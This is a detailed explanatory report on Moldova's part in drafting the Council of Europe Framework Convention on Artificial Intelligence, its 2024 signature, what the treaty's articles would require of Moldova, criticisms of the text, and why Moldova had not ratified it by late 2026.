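# Moldova and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

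## From the drafting committee to the signature in Vilnius, 2019 to September 2024

On 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Moldova signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, as did nine other signatories. The treaty's full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The Council of Europe presents the convention, number 225 in its treaty series, as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers the whole lifecycle of AI systems, and its rules are not tied to any particular technology. Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people and a candidate for European Union membership since 2022, had sent people to the drafting committees for years. It had not yet ratified the convention, so it was not yet bound by its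 obligations.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It has 46 member states, including Moldova, which joined in 1995. It is older than the European Union and separate from it, although every EU country is also a member and people often confuse the two. Its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights. The organisation makes much of its law by treaty. National delegates negotiate a text, the Committee of Ministers (the member states' foreign ministers, or ambassadors standing in for them) adopts it, and each country then decides whether to join.

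A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and principles and lets each country choose the laws and institutions it will use to meet them. The Council of Europe used the same form in the 1990s to protect national minorities. The form makes agreement easier among countries with very different legal systems, but readers cannot learn from the treaty text alone what will change in a given country.

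### What a signature does

To join the convention, a state first signs it, formally declaring that it intends to join. It then ratifies the convention, consenting to be bound, and completes this step by depositing an instrument of ratification with the Council of Europe. The state becomes a Party, with the duties the treaty lays down, only when it has ratified and the treaty is in force for it. Moldova's Constitution gives Parliament the power to ratify treaties, so a minister's signature in Vilnius could not by itself make Moldova a Party.

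Even before ratifying, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

This duty forbids a signatory from actively undermining the treaty before it takes effect. It requires no new statute or regulator, and a government that signs and then does nothing for several years is not in breach. In the case of this convention, a law barring people from ever contesting a decision in which an AI system had a part might be a breach, though even then lawyers would argue over it. Moldova was therefore under a limited legal obligation from 5 September 2024, but nobody could have used it to demand that a Moldovan ministry assess the risks of its software.

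### Moldova in the drafting committees

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI worked until the end of 2021 and issued final recommendations.

The Council of Europe's *Members of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), a list dated 29 November of that year, names only one Moldovan, Veronica Crețu, an "independent expert". Some twenty states, including Romania, had a single member, but Moldova was the only state on the list with nobody from a ministry, an agency or any other public body. The list does not show who attended the meetings.

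CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), conducted the negotiation itself, which opened in April 2022. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group that attended, correctly predicted in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) that the process would take two years. The CAI held ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Moldova is on the secretariat's list of participants for all ten, though its representatives changed considerably.

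The first plenary met in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. It drafted an outline of the elements of a binding instrument, according to Global Partners Digital, a policy organisation that followed the talks. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants, 1st Plenary Meeting* (2022) lists two Moldovans. Olga Tumuruc, expert director at the Electronic Governance Agency, the state body responsible for digital public services, headed the delegation. Crețu was her substitute, still listed as an independent expert but now with "Good Governance and Data for Development" after her name.

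The *List of Participants, 2nd Plenary Meeting* (2022) includes the same two people for the meeting of 21 to 23 September, where delegates first saw treaty language. The agenda in the committee's record (Council of Europe, 2022) lists a presentation and a first reading of the "zero draft", the initial text from which the negotiation would start. Working papers beside those items are marked "restricted".

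The *List of Participants, 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) and the *List of Participants, 4th Plenary Meeting* (2023), for January and February 2023, again include Tumuruc and Crețu. The secretariat now listed Crețu under a new affiliation, as a substitute expert from the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative in which governments and civil society groups work on transparency. The February meeting had a revised zero draft to negotiate, according to *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, a page from Digital Watch, an observatory of digital policy. All four of these early plenaries were hybrid, so listed participants may have attended in person or online.

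Moldova then had no government official listed at two consecutive plenaries. The *List of Participants, 5th Plenary Meeting* (2023), for 19 to 21 April 2023, names only Crețu, under the Open Government Partnership. The *List of Participants, 6th Plenary Meeting* (2023), for 31 May to 2 June, has the same single entry. Crețu may well have had instructions from Chișinău, which participant lists would not show.

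A government official returned in the autumn. The *List of Participants, 7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) lists only one Moldovan at the plenary of 24 to 26 October 2023, Irina Buzu, an adviser in the office of the Deputy Prime Minister. Moldova has more than one deputy prime minister, and the entry does not name hers. This was the only one of the ten meetings that Crețu did not attend. The *List of Participants, 8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) includes both Buzu and Crețu at the meeting of 5 to 8 December, with Crețu now listed as an "envoy" of the Open Government Partnership.

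At that December meeting, the committee decided to publish the draft as it stood after the second reading. Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* describes the published text as the basis for a third and final reading, with a plan to finish by March 2024 and to adopt the convention at ministerial level in May. Buzu and Crețu both attended the January session (*List of Participants, 9th Plenary Meeting*, 2024) and the session of 11 to 14 March (*List of Participants, 10th Plenary Meeting*, 2024). Digital Watch's *10th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* had announced the March session as the last, for final changes to the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, as planned.

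### How much of a part was it?

The ten lists show Crețu at nine plenaries, and Tumuruc and Buzu at four each. At least one Moldovan state official attended eight. Whatever continuity Moldova had from CAHAI to the final text came from Crețu, who was outside government. Moldova sent nobody from the Ministry of Justice, whose minister would sign the convention, or from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, although many other countries sent lawyers from those two ministries.

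The Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization (MDED), which drafts Moldova's AI legislation, prepared a white paper on data governance and AI, the *Cartea Albă privind Guvernanța Datelor și Inteligența Artificială*, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. In it the ministry writes that Moldova had a representative on the CAI and took a direct part in negotiating and drafting the convention. Moldova clearly had a representative, but the claim about its direct part is harder to assess. Attending a plenary counts as taking part in a negotiation in the ordinary sense, and the ministry may have meant only that. It could also have meant that Moldovan delegates proposed wording or argued for or against wording proposed by others, which attendance alone doesn't establish.

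The committee's meeting reports are the obvious place to look for more, but the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), for instance, is organised by agenda item and by the decisions of the committee as a whole. Some of the working papers were also restricted, as at the second plenary. Without a proposal that bears Moldova's name, there is no good ground for crediting the country with any clause of the convention, or for saying that it contributed none.

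At the last plenary, Moldova had two people listed, Romania five, the United Kingdom fourteen and Türkiye twenty-seven. A large team can cover side meetings, check each amendment against domestic law and keep its capital informed overnight, while a team of two can do less of this. Still, delegation size is a poor guide to what a government does next. Türkiye was not among the first signatories, but Iceland was, even though the secretariat had marked it "no representative" at all ten plenaries.

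Iceland's case is also a reason to read official summaries of the drafting with some care. The Council of Europe credits the negotiation to its 46 member states, the European Union and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Israel, Japan, Australia and the Holy See. Companies, civil society groups and academics contributed as observers. This list is accurate about who had the right to negotiate, but it does not show which countries used that right and which hardly did. Moldova attended all ten meetings, a better record than that of several larger states. Croatia, for example, missed six plenaries in a row.

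The White Paper also shows what the ministry wanted from AI policy before there was a convention to sign. The ministry calls it a preliminary instrument, to be followed by a national policy document and an action plan. Its stated vision is for Moldova to become a valued participant in the European and global AI field and to contribute to global norms and standards. Sending delegates to the CAI fits that ambition. Its principles include respect for human rights and democratic values, and AI that stays under human control, with people taking responsibility for it. The justice minister made similar points in Vilnius.

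Yet the ministry recommends that Moldova's future AI policy follow international guidelines from the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture), without naming the Council of Europe. The omission may only reflect timing, since the Council of Europe's convention was still a draft, but it suggests where the ministry's attention lay. The ministry also recommends rapid changes to Moldova's rules and governance, citing the prospect of joining the EU.

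### The signature

The domestic steps before Vilnius went through Parliament's Committee on Foreign Policy and European Integration. *Moldova to sign CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a report by the Moldovan news agency IPN, presents the signing as settled once the committee had formally endorsed it. The endorsement gave political clearance to sign, but ratification requires a vote of Parliament itself.

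International law lets a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister sign a treaty by virtue of office. A justice minister normally also needs "full powers", a document in which the state authorises a named person to sign. The Moldovan press reports of the signing mention neither full powers nor a government decision to issue them. This omission is unsurprising in short news items and casts no doubt on the signature, which the Council of Europe announced as valid the same day.

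The justice minister, Veronica Mihailov-Moraru, signed the convention during a working visit to Lithuania. IPN's *Moldova signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives the fuller version of her remarks. She called the convention both a legal instrument and a promise that people would develop and use AI for the public good and the well-being of Moldova's citizens. She said Moldova wanted to balance room for innovation with the protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She also wanted a human-centric approach in which "human oversight and responsibility remain at the heart of AI systems".

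The state news agency Moldpres carried nearly the same words in *Moldova signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with small differences of translation, so both agencies probably worked from one official statement. It is a fairly standard statement of principle. In both reports, the minister names neither a Moldovan law that would have to change nor a date for ratification. The Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said that day that she hoped ratifications would follow quickly so that the treaty could enter into force. This requires five signatories to ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

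Moldpres and IPN again use almost the same words on the relation to EU law, describing the convention as complementary to the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which Moldova would write into its national legislation on joining the EU. That description is reasonable, since the AI Act is a detailed regulation, much of it about what companies must do before they sell or use certain systems in the EU market, while the convention binds states and sets out principles. On the official account in September 2024, Moldova's two sets of AI commitments would take effect at different times. The convention could bind Moldova as soon as Parliament ratified it and enough other signatories did the same, while the AI Act would wait for accession.

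The other nine signatories in Vilnius were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union. Seven of the ten, counting Moldova, were Council of Europe member states, and no EU country signed in its own name that day. Moldova and Georgia were the only candidates for EU membership. The group was an odd mix that included the United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, and Andorra and San Marino, two of Europe's smallest states. Signing early put Moldova in flattering company and required little of the government. It would be unfair to call the signature only a gesture after two years of plenaries, but it did not in itself oblige the government to do more.

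### The promised seat in the Conference of the Parties

By signing the Framework Convention, a state takes on only the duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. IPN's report before the signing overstated this commitment. It said that by signing, member states commit themselves to keeping AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage of a system's life, which is a fair summary of what the convention asks of its Parties.

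Moldova could already cooperate with other member states on responsible AI policy and share good practice with them, although the report also said that signature would make this possible. It had belonged to the Council of Europe for 29 years and had just spent two years in a committee with all the other members. The convention may well give such cooperation more structure, but this again applies to Parties.

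The most specific promise was that signing would ensure Moldova's representation in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee how countries apply the convention. Signing alone could not do this. Under Article 23 the Conference consists of representatives of the Parties, and a Council of Europe member joins the convention by signing and then ratifying it. On 5 September 2024 nobody had ratified it, so there were no Parties and no Conference. Perhaps the promise meant only that signing was a first step towards representation, and the need to ratify was left out somewhere between the ministry and the newsroom.

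Before ratifying, Moldova could still get a weaker version of what was promised. The Parties will write the Conference's rules of procedure once the convention is in force, and they may decide to admit signatories as observers. Moldova could then follow the discussion but not vote on the Conference's recommendations.

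## What the convention would require of Moldova

If Moldova became a Party, it would take on about twenty articles of duties covering how people design, buy and use AI systems. Few of these articles name a law Parliament would have to pass or an agency the government would have to create. The Council of Europe (2024) published the treaty with an explanatory report in which the drafters comment on each article. It notes that the report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the report is still the best guide to what the drafters meant, because the states' negotiating positions remain confidential.

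Most of the duties require each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" allows a government to rely on a suitable data protection law it already has. The drafters also accept administrative guidance, circulars, court decisions and industry agreements as measures. Under Article 1(2), the effort should match how severe and how probable the harm is. A Moldovan ministry would therefore have much more to do if it used AI to rank asylum claims than if it used AI to transcribe its meetings.

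Moldova could not opt out of individual articles. Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states, and Moldova is a unitary state.

### Which systems and whose

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took the definition from one the OECD adopted in November 2023. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it also aligns with the definition in the EU's AI Act. The drafters meant to exclude simpler software that only follows rules written by people. The convention would therefore cover a program that had learned from old case files to predict fraud, but not one that refuses a benefit to everyone above a fixed income. Moldova could make the definition more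 precise in its own law but could not narrow it.

The convention covers activities throughout the life of an AI system, from planning and data collection to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. How much Moldova would have to do depends on who is using the system.

Article 3(1)(a) would require Moldova to apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The Explanatory Report defines public authorities to include national, regional and municipal bodies, independent public bodies, and private persons who exercise official powers. If the city of Bălți hired a firm to run an AI system that allocated kindergarten places, the firm's work would count as the city's own, and Moldova would be responsible for it.

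A bank, an employer or a social media platform acting on its own account comes under Article 3(1)(b), which is looser. Moldova would have to "address" the risks from such companies' AI in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. According to the explanatory report, the state must have some measure in place, not just acknowledge the risks. But the measure need not be a new law, and voluntary schemes can count.

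### The private-actor declaration

Each Party has to declare how it will deal with these companies. It can apply Chapters II to VI of the convention, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the chapters. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it chose other appropriate measures. The European Union filed its declaration when it ratified in May 2026, and will apply the chapters to companies by enforcing the AI Act.

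The Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, as stored on 23 October 2026, lists no declaration by Moldova. Article 3 allows a state to make one when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification. Moldova's choice is therefore still open, but it would have to decide by the time it ratified. It could amend the declaration at any time afterwards.

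It is unclear how much the choice matters, and Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because the state keeps wide discretion under both. Suppose a bank in Chișinău refuses someone a loan because of an AI system's score, and the refusal significantly affects that person's rights. If Moldova had followed Norway, it would have to take measures under the convention's article on remedies, including measures to ensure the customer has enough information to contest the refusal. If it had followed Ukraine, it might be able to rely on a voluntary code for banks, provided the code addressed the risk. But a country that had made Ukraine's choice could still legislate more strictly than Norway. The practical difference is probably in what other Parties could expect Moldova to account for.

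The EU's declaration would suit Moldova, a candidate country, as a model only as far as Moldovan law contained the AI Act's rules. A related clause, Article 27(2), lets EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, and also covers other Parties bound by those rules. The drafters had in mind countries that take part in the EU's internal market. Moldova would probably not come under the clause just by copying the AI Act into national law before accession.

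### What falls outside

Under one of the three exemptions in Article 3, Moldova would not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carried them out. Those activities would still have to comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the drafters, the convention still covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when their intended use is unrelated to national security.

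The convention excludes national defence entirely, in wording taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A university in Chișinău could train a face recognition model in its laboratory without the convention applying, but the convention probably would apply if the university tested the model on passers-by.

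### Human rights and democratic processes

Article 4 contains the broadest duty, which would require Moldova to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations, such as those under the European Convention on Human Rights. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. They describe the duty as an obligation of result, meaning that the state may choose its methods as long as the outcome conforms with its obligations.

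Stoyanova thinks, with some reason, that this description is confusing. Human rights courts do not find a state in breach every time harm occurs. They ask what the state knew, whether it could have prevented the harm, and whether it would have been reasonable to expect it to. If the required result is only that the state regulates AI, the description is accurate but does not show how strict the rules must be. At a minimum, Moldova would have to check whether its existing laws and institutions still protect people when a decision involves AI, and fill any gaps.

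Under Article 5, Moldova would have to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. It would also have to seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The drafters give as examples cybersecurity measures against foreign interference in elections and measures against disinformation. Read literally, the article requires the state to try and lets it choose the means. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir sees no reason to treat Article 5 as weaker than Article 4. She would read both in light of the treaty's purpose, which is full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

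### The principles

Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles, and Article 6 lets each Party implement them in a way that suits its legal system. Some of the principles are worded more strongly than others.

Articles 8, 9 and 11 are the firmest, since each would require Moldova to "ensure" something. Article 8 covers transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content. The drafters mention labels and watermarks, where the technology works. Article 9 requires that someone be accountable when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether through civil liability, criminal law or administrative procedure. Article 11 covers privacy and personal data. All three articles set the required result in general terms and would let Moldova choose how to achieve it.

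Moldova would also have to take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7), which the drafters say partly means not reducing people to "mere data points". Article 10, on equality, requires measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect the ban on discrimination, and further measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. Besides forbidding a biased recruitment system, for example, Moldova would have to do something about the older inequalities that such systems learn from, though the article does not specify how much.

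Articles 12 and 13 leave Moldova the most discretion. Article 12 would require it to take measures to promote reliability "as appropriate". Article 13 seems hard to breach, because it only calls on Parties to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under an authority's supervision, which many countries call regulatory sandboxes.

### Remedies and safeguards for individuals

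Article 14 would require Moldova to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI activities. The duty applies only as far as the state's international obligations already require remedies, but this limit makes little difference for Moldova because Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already requires it to provide an effective remedy.

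If a person lost a disability benefit after an AI system flagged their file, the authority would need to have documented relevant information about the system and how it was using it. It would have to give that information to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the person affected. The information would have to be sufficient for the person to contest the decision, and they would need to be able to complain effectively to a competent authority. Moldova could decide which authority would hear complaints and what form the information took.

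Moldova could also largely decide when these duties applied. They cover only systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and the duty to give enough information to contest a decision covers only decisions that AI made or "substantially informed". The explanatory report leaves both thresholds to each Party, within the limits of human rights law. An authority could argue that its official had made the decision and had barely considered the AI's score.

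The Romanian version of the convention, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială*, published in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026, translates "remedies" as *căi de atac*, a phrase that Romanian-speaking lawyers often use for appeals against court judgments. This could mislead readers because the English word is broader. Only the English and French texts are authentic, so Moldovan legislators would do well to check their own version against them.

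Where an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of their rights, Article 15 would require Moldova to ensure that the procedural safeguards already in its law and in international law remained effective. The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example, but the article does not mention it. Moldova would also have to "seek to ensure", as the context required, that people knew they were dealing with an AI system and not a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice, but a covert police operation would not.

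### Managing risk

Article 16 comes closest to prescribing a method. Moldova would have to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and likely its effects could be. They must apply repeatedly through the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also take in the views of people whose rights are at stake, and require testing before first use and after major changes.

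Moldova could choose who assesses the risks of AI systems. It could sort systems into risk classes by law, as the EU does, require the organisation responsible for each system to assess it, or combine the two. It could also limit the assessment requirement to certain categories of system. The convention contains no risk classes of its own.

Article 16(4) would oblige Moldova to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considered incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention itself bans no uses, and Moldova would decide which ones were incompatible. For example, it could comply by examining live face recognition in public squares and concluding that other safeguards were enough. It would have a weaker claim to compliance if it never considered the question.

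### Consultation, skills, reporting and oversight

The duties on public consultation and digital literacy are soft. Moldova would seek to ensure that important questions about AI received public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate" (Article 19), and could choose the topics and the format. It would also encourage and promote digital literacy for everyone and specialist skills for those who assess AI risks (Article 20). The drafters count judges and data protection authorities among these specialists. Moldova would have to implement the whole convention without discrimination (Article 17) and with due account of the needs of children and people with disabilities (Article 18).

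Article 24 would require Moldova to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that. The report would have to cover both public authorities and private companies. The Conference will decide the format.

Article 26 would also require Moldova to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, and to ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Moldova could give the task to its data protection authority, equality council or ombudsman, divide it among them, or create a new body. The drafters understand independence as sufficient distance from the executive and the legislature, but add that an oversight function inside a government body may qualify. That is lenient, because an office within the ministry that promotes AI could meet the standard on paper and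 still have trouble convincing people that it was impartial about the ministry's own projects.

### Criticisms and replies

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, including Moldova's, gave its formal opinion on 18 April 2024, a month before the Committee of Ministers adopted the text. The opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), passed by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, an online commentary. The Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted its uneven treatment of public and private actors, which in its view "creates a significant loophole", since private firms develop and deploy many AI systems. It also thought that letting each country write its own declaration was bad for legal certainty.

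Ævarsdóttir, the Assembly's rapporteur, called the arrangement "à la carte". She would have preferred equal coverage, or at least coverage by default with a conditional opt-out. She did not propose reopening the point, because some negotiating states would not accept equal coverage and the compromise had been hard to reach. She saw the duty to report, which also covers private companies, as compensation for the loophole. She also wanted the Assembly to call on all Council of Europe members, when ratifying, to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, and it did so. That appeal includes Moldova but isn't binding. Reporting is a safeguard if other governments read the reports and ask awkward questions, but it would not by itself give the refused bank customer anything.

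The exemptions drew equally strong objections. Civil society groups, Amnesty International and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions opposed the national security exemption, which Ævarsdóttir called "completely unjustified". She pointed out that the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention does cover national security, with exceptions where necessary. The drafters reply that human rights law continues to apply, so any interference must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. That protection is important, and it applies to Moldova, which is already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. But if Moldova's intelligence service used AI to pick out people for surveillance, the new convention would not require Moldova to assess the risks or cover the practice in its reports.

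The Assembly proposed replacing the exemption with a power to restrict the convention where national security or defence made it necessary. It also wanted explicit references to human review and free elections, protection for whistleblowers, and a list of powers for the oversight bodies. None of these amendments appears in the treaty.

Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce such a general text. In a March 2024 statement quoted by Ævarsdóttir, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the provisions' "largely declarative nature" would lead countries to apply them differently. The national human rights institutions objected to phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", to the lack of criteria for bans, and to weak oversight. The convention has little enforcement machinery. The Conference of the Parties can make recommendations, which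 Parties should consider in good faith but need not follow. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court and no fines, and nobody in Moldova could bring a complaint under it to the European Court of Human Rights.

Ævarsdóttir shared much of this criticism, but she thought the Conference could review each country properly with its powers to identify problems and make recommendations. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director whom she quotes, was disappointed with the text but expected the Conference to develop it, as similar committees had done for the Council's treaties on data protection and cybercrime. Whether that happens will depend on which states ratify and how seriously they take the reviews.

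Stoyanova offers a different defence, arguing that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker than detailed ones. Under the AI Act, a system used to examine asylum claims can fall outside the "high-risk" category, and so avoid most of the obligations attached to it, if for example it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no such category, so its general duties apply to every system within its scope. The argument is fair for Articles 4 and 16 but weaker for Articles 14 and 15, which have their own thresholds. Stoyanova also finds that negotiators weakened protections in successive drafts, removing among other things an explicit right to human review.

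A person in Moldova harmed by an AI system could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets people's rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help it do so. When she wrote in 2025, the court had not decided a case about harm from AI. The closest case was *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), on facial recognition.

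## Why Moldova is not yet bound: ratification from September 2024 to December 2026

A stored copy of the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, from 23 October 2026 shows that Moldova had signed the convention but not ratified it. The convention was not in force for any other signatory either. Moldova therefore still had only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

News and web searches in early December 2026 found no Moldovan bill to ratify the convention. They did not cover Parliament's register of bills, so there could be one that no news outlet reported. That seems unlikely, because the state news agency, Moldpres, covers even obscure ratifications. By 19 November, for example, it had reported a first-reading vote on a military-technical agreement with Ukraine (*Parlamentul a votat proiectul pentru ratificarea Acordului dintre Guvernul Republicii Moldova*).

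### Counting the ratifications

Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after that requirement is met. A state that ratifies later has the same three-month wait, counted from its own ratification.

The October list has 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the European Union. Only the EU had ratified the treaty. Its ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty therefore needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

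No EU country has signed in its own name, so the three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states would most likely come from the 15 that have already signed. These include Moldova, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Ratification by Moldova would count towards both the three and the required total of five, while ratification by Japan or the United States would count only towards the total.

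Eleven signatures steadily followed the original ten, beginning with Montenegro's in November 2024. The most recent was Albania's on 15 June 2026, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced as the twenty-first. But in more than two years no state had ratified, so Moldova was not behind other states.

The Dutch database copies the authoritative record kept by the Council of Europe's treaty office. The change log in Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* shows that updates arrive between four days and about a month late, so the database's October list could be missing a ratification from that month. But for the convention to be in force in December 2026, the fifth ratification would have had to arrive by the end of August, and the list would almost certainly have shown it.

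An August 2025 update to Jeremy Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), an article on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, wrongly states that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The update lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but the United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed in its own name. The first ratification came more than six months after 1 November 2025.

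### The EU ratifies in Chișinău

The European Union made that first ratification in Chișinău, Moldova's capital, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Moldova had chaired the Committee of Ministers since 14 November 2025, and its term ended that day with a ministerial session in the city.

The European Parliament had already consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed in Vilnius in 2024 and had not yet ratified the convention.

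Moldpres' *Moldova signs new legal instruments of Council of Europe* (2026) reports that Moldova's foreign minister, Mihai Popșoi, signed two treaties that day. One was a protocol on mutual assistance in criminal matters, which among other things makes it easier to hear people by modern means of communication. The other was a convention on the co-production of television series. Popșoi also gave the Secretary General, Alain Berset, Moldova's instrument of ratification for a protocol on personal data.

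The agency's account, which draws on the foreign ministry, does not mention the AI convention. Popșoi may have spoken about it elsewhere during the session, but there is no sign of a promise to ratify. If the government had been ready, this would have been an obvious day to deposit its ratification, because Moldova was the host, the Secretary General was present, and the EU was ratifying the same treaty.

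### How Moldova ratifies a treaty

The personal data protocol is a good guide to the AI convention's remaining steps. It modernises Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, to which Moldova has been a party since 2008. Moldova's President approved the signing of the protocol by decree in December 2022, and Moldova signed it in Strasbourg on 9 February 2023.

The government approved a ratification bill on 4 March 2026 under Article 14(2) of Law 595/1999, Moldova's law on international treaties. Under that provision, the government sends the bill to the President, who then submits it to Parliament. The President did this for the Paris climate agreement in 2017, as recorded in Stopfals' *Lista inițiativelor legislative înaintate în Parlament de către Preşedintele Republicii Moldova*, a list of presidential bills.

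The bill has only four articles. They ratify the protocol, require the government to take the measures needed to apply it, require the foreign ministry to notify the depositary, and set the date the law takes effect. Most of the detail is in the attached sixteen-page justification in the Moldovan government's *Privind aprobarea proiectului de lege pentru ratificarea Protocolului de amendare a Convenției* (2026). There the justice ministry had to explain whether the protocol fitted the Constitution and EU law, which Moldovan laws would have to change, whether Moldova needed a new institution, who would report to Strasbourg, and what it would cost.

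Most of this was easy for the data protocol. Moldova had passed a new data protection law in July 2024, modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and due to take effect on 23 August 2026. The ministry could therefore write that no further legislation was necessary. The existing data protection authority would handle supervision. The ministry admitted that nobody had estimated the cost of adapting laws and institutions.

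Parliament votes on such a bill as an organic law, which under the Constitution needs at least two readings and a majority of all elected deputies. The readings can follow each other quickly. *Convenția care va permite Ucrainei să solicite despăgubiri de la Federația Rusă* (Ganev, 2026) reported the first reading of a convention on war damage claims for Ukraine on 9 July 2026, and *Deputații au ratificat Convenția care va permite Ucrainei să solicite despăgubiri* (Moldpres) shows that deputies had completed the ratification by 23 July.

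The President then promulgates the law, or may send it back to Parliament once for another vote. After the law is published in the official gazette, the foreign ministry can deposit the instrument of ratification in Strasbourg. Moldova deposited its instrument for the data protocol ten weeks after the government's approval, so nearly all of the three years and three months between signature and deposit passed before Parliament had a bill to vote on.

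The government's draft said the ratification law would take effect on 23 August, together with the new data protection law, but Popșoi deposited the instrument in May. Either Parliament changed the date or the ministry deposited the instrument before the law took effect.

At the same pace, Moldova would deposit its ratification of the AI convention in December 2027. But one case is a poor basis for a forecast, and the AI convention requires harder decisions than the data protocol did. The government would have to name an independent oversight mechanism and decide what to put in its declaration on private actors. The ministry had no such choice to make with the data protocol, which allowed no reservations.

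### Reasons for the delay

No Moldovan official appears to have said publicly why Moldova has not ratified the convention. Any explanation is therefore a guess, though some are better supported than others.

The most plausible explanation is that the government wants its own AI law first. It also legislated before ratifying the data protocol, and it had a practical reason, since a country that ratifies after legislating can be fairly sure that it already complies. The ministry of economic development opened consultation on its draft AI law only in November 2026. The convention does not require this order, however, and a framework treaty leaves plenty of room to ratify first and fill in the details afterwards.

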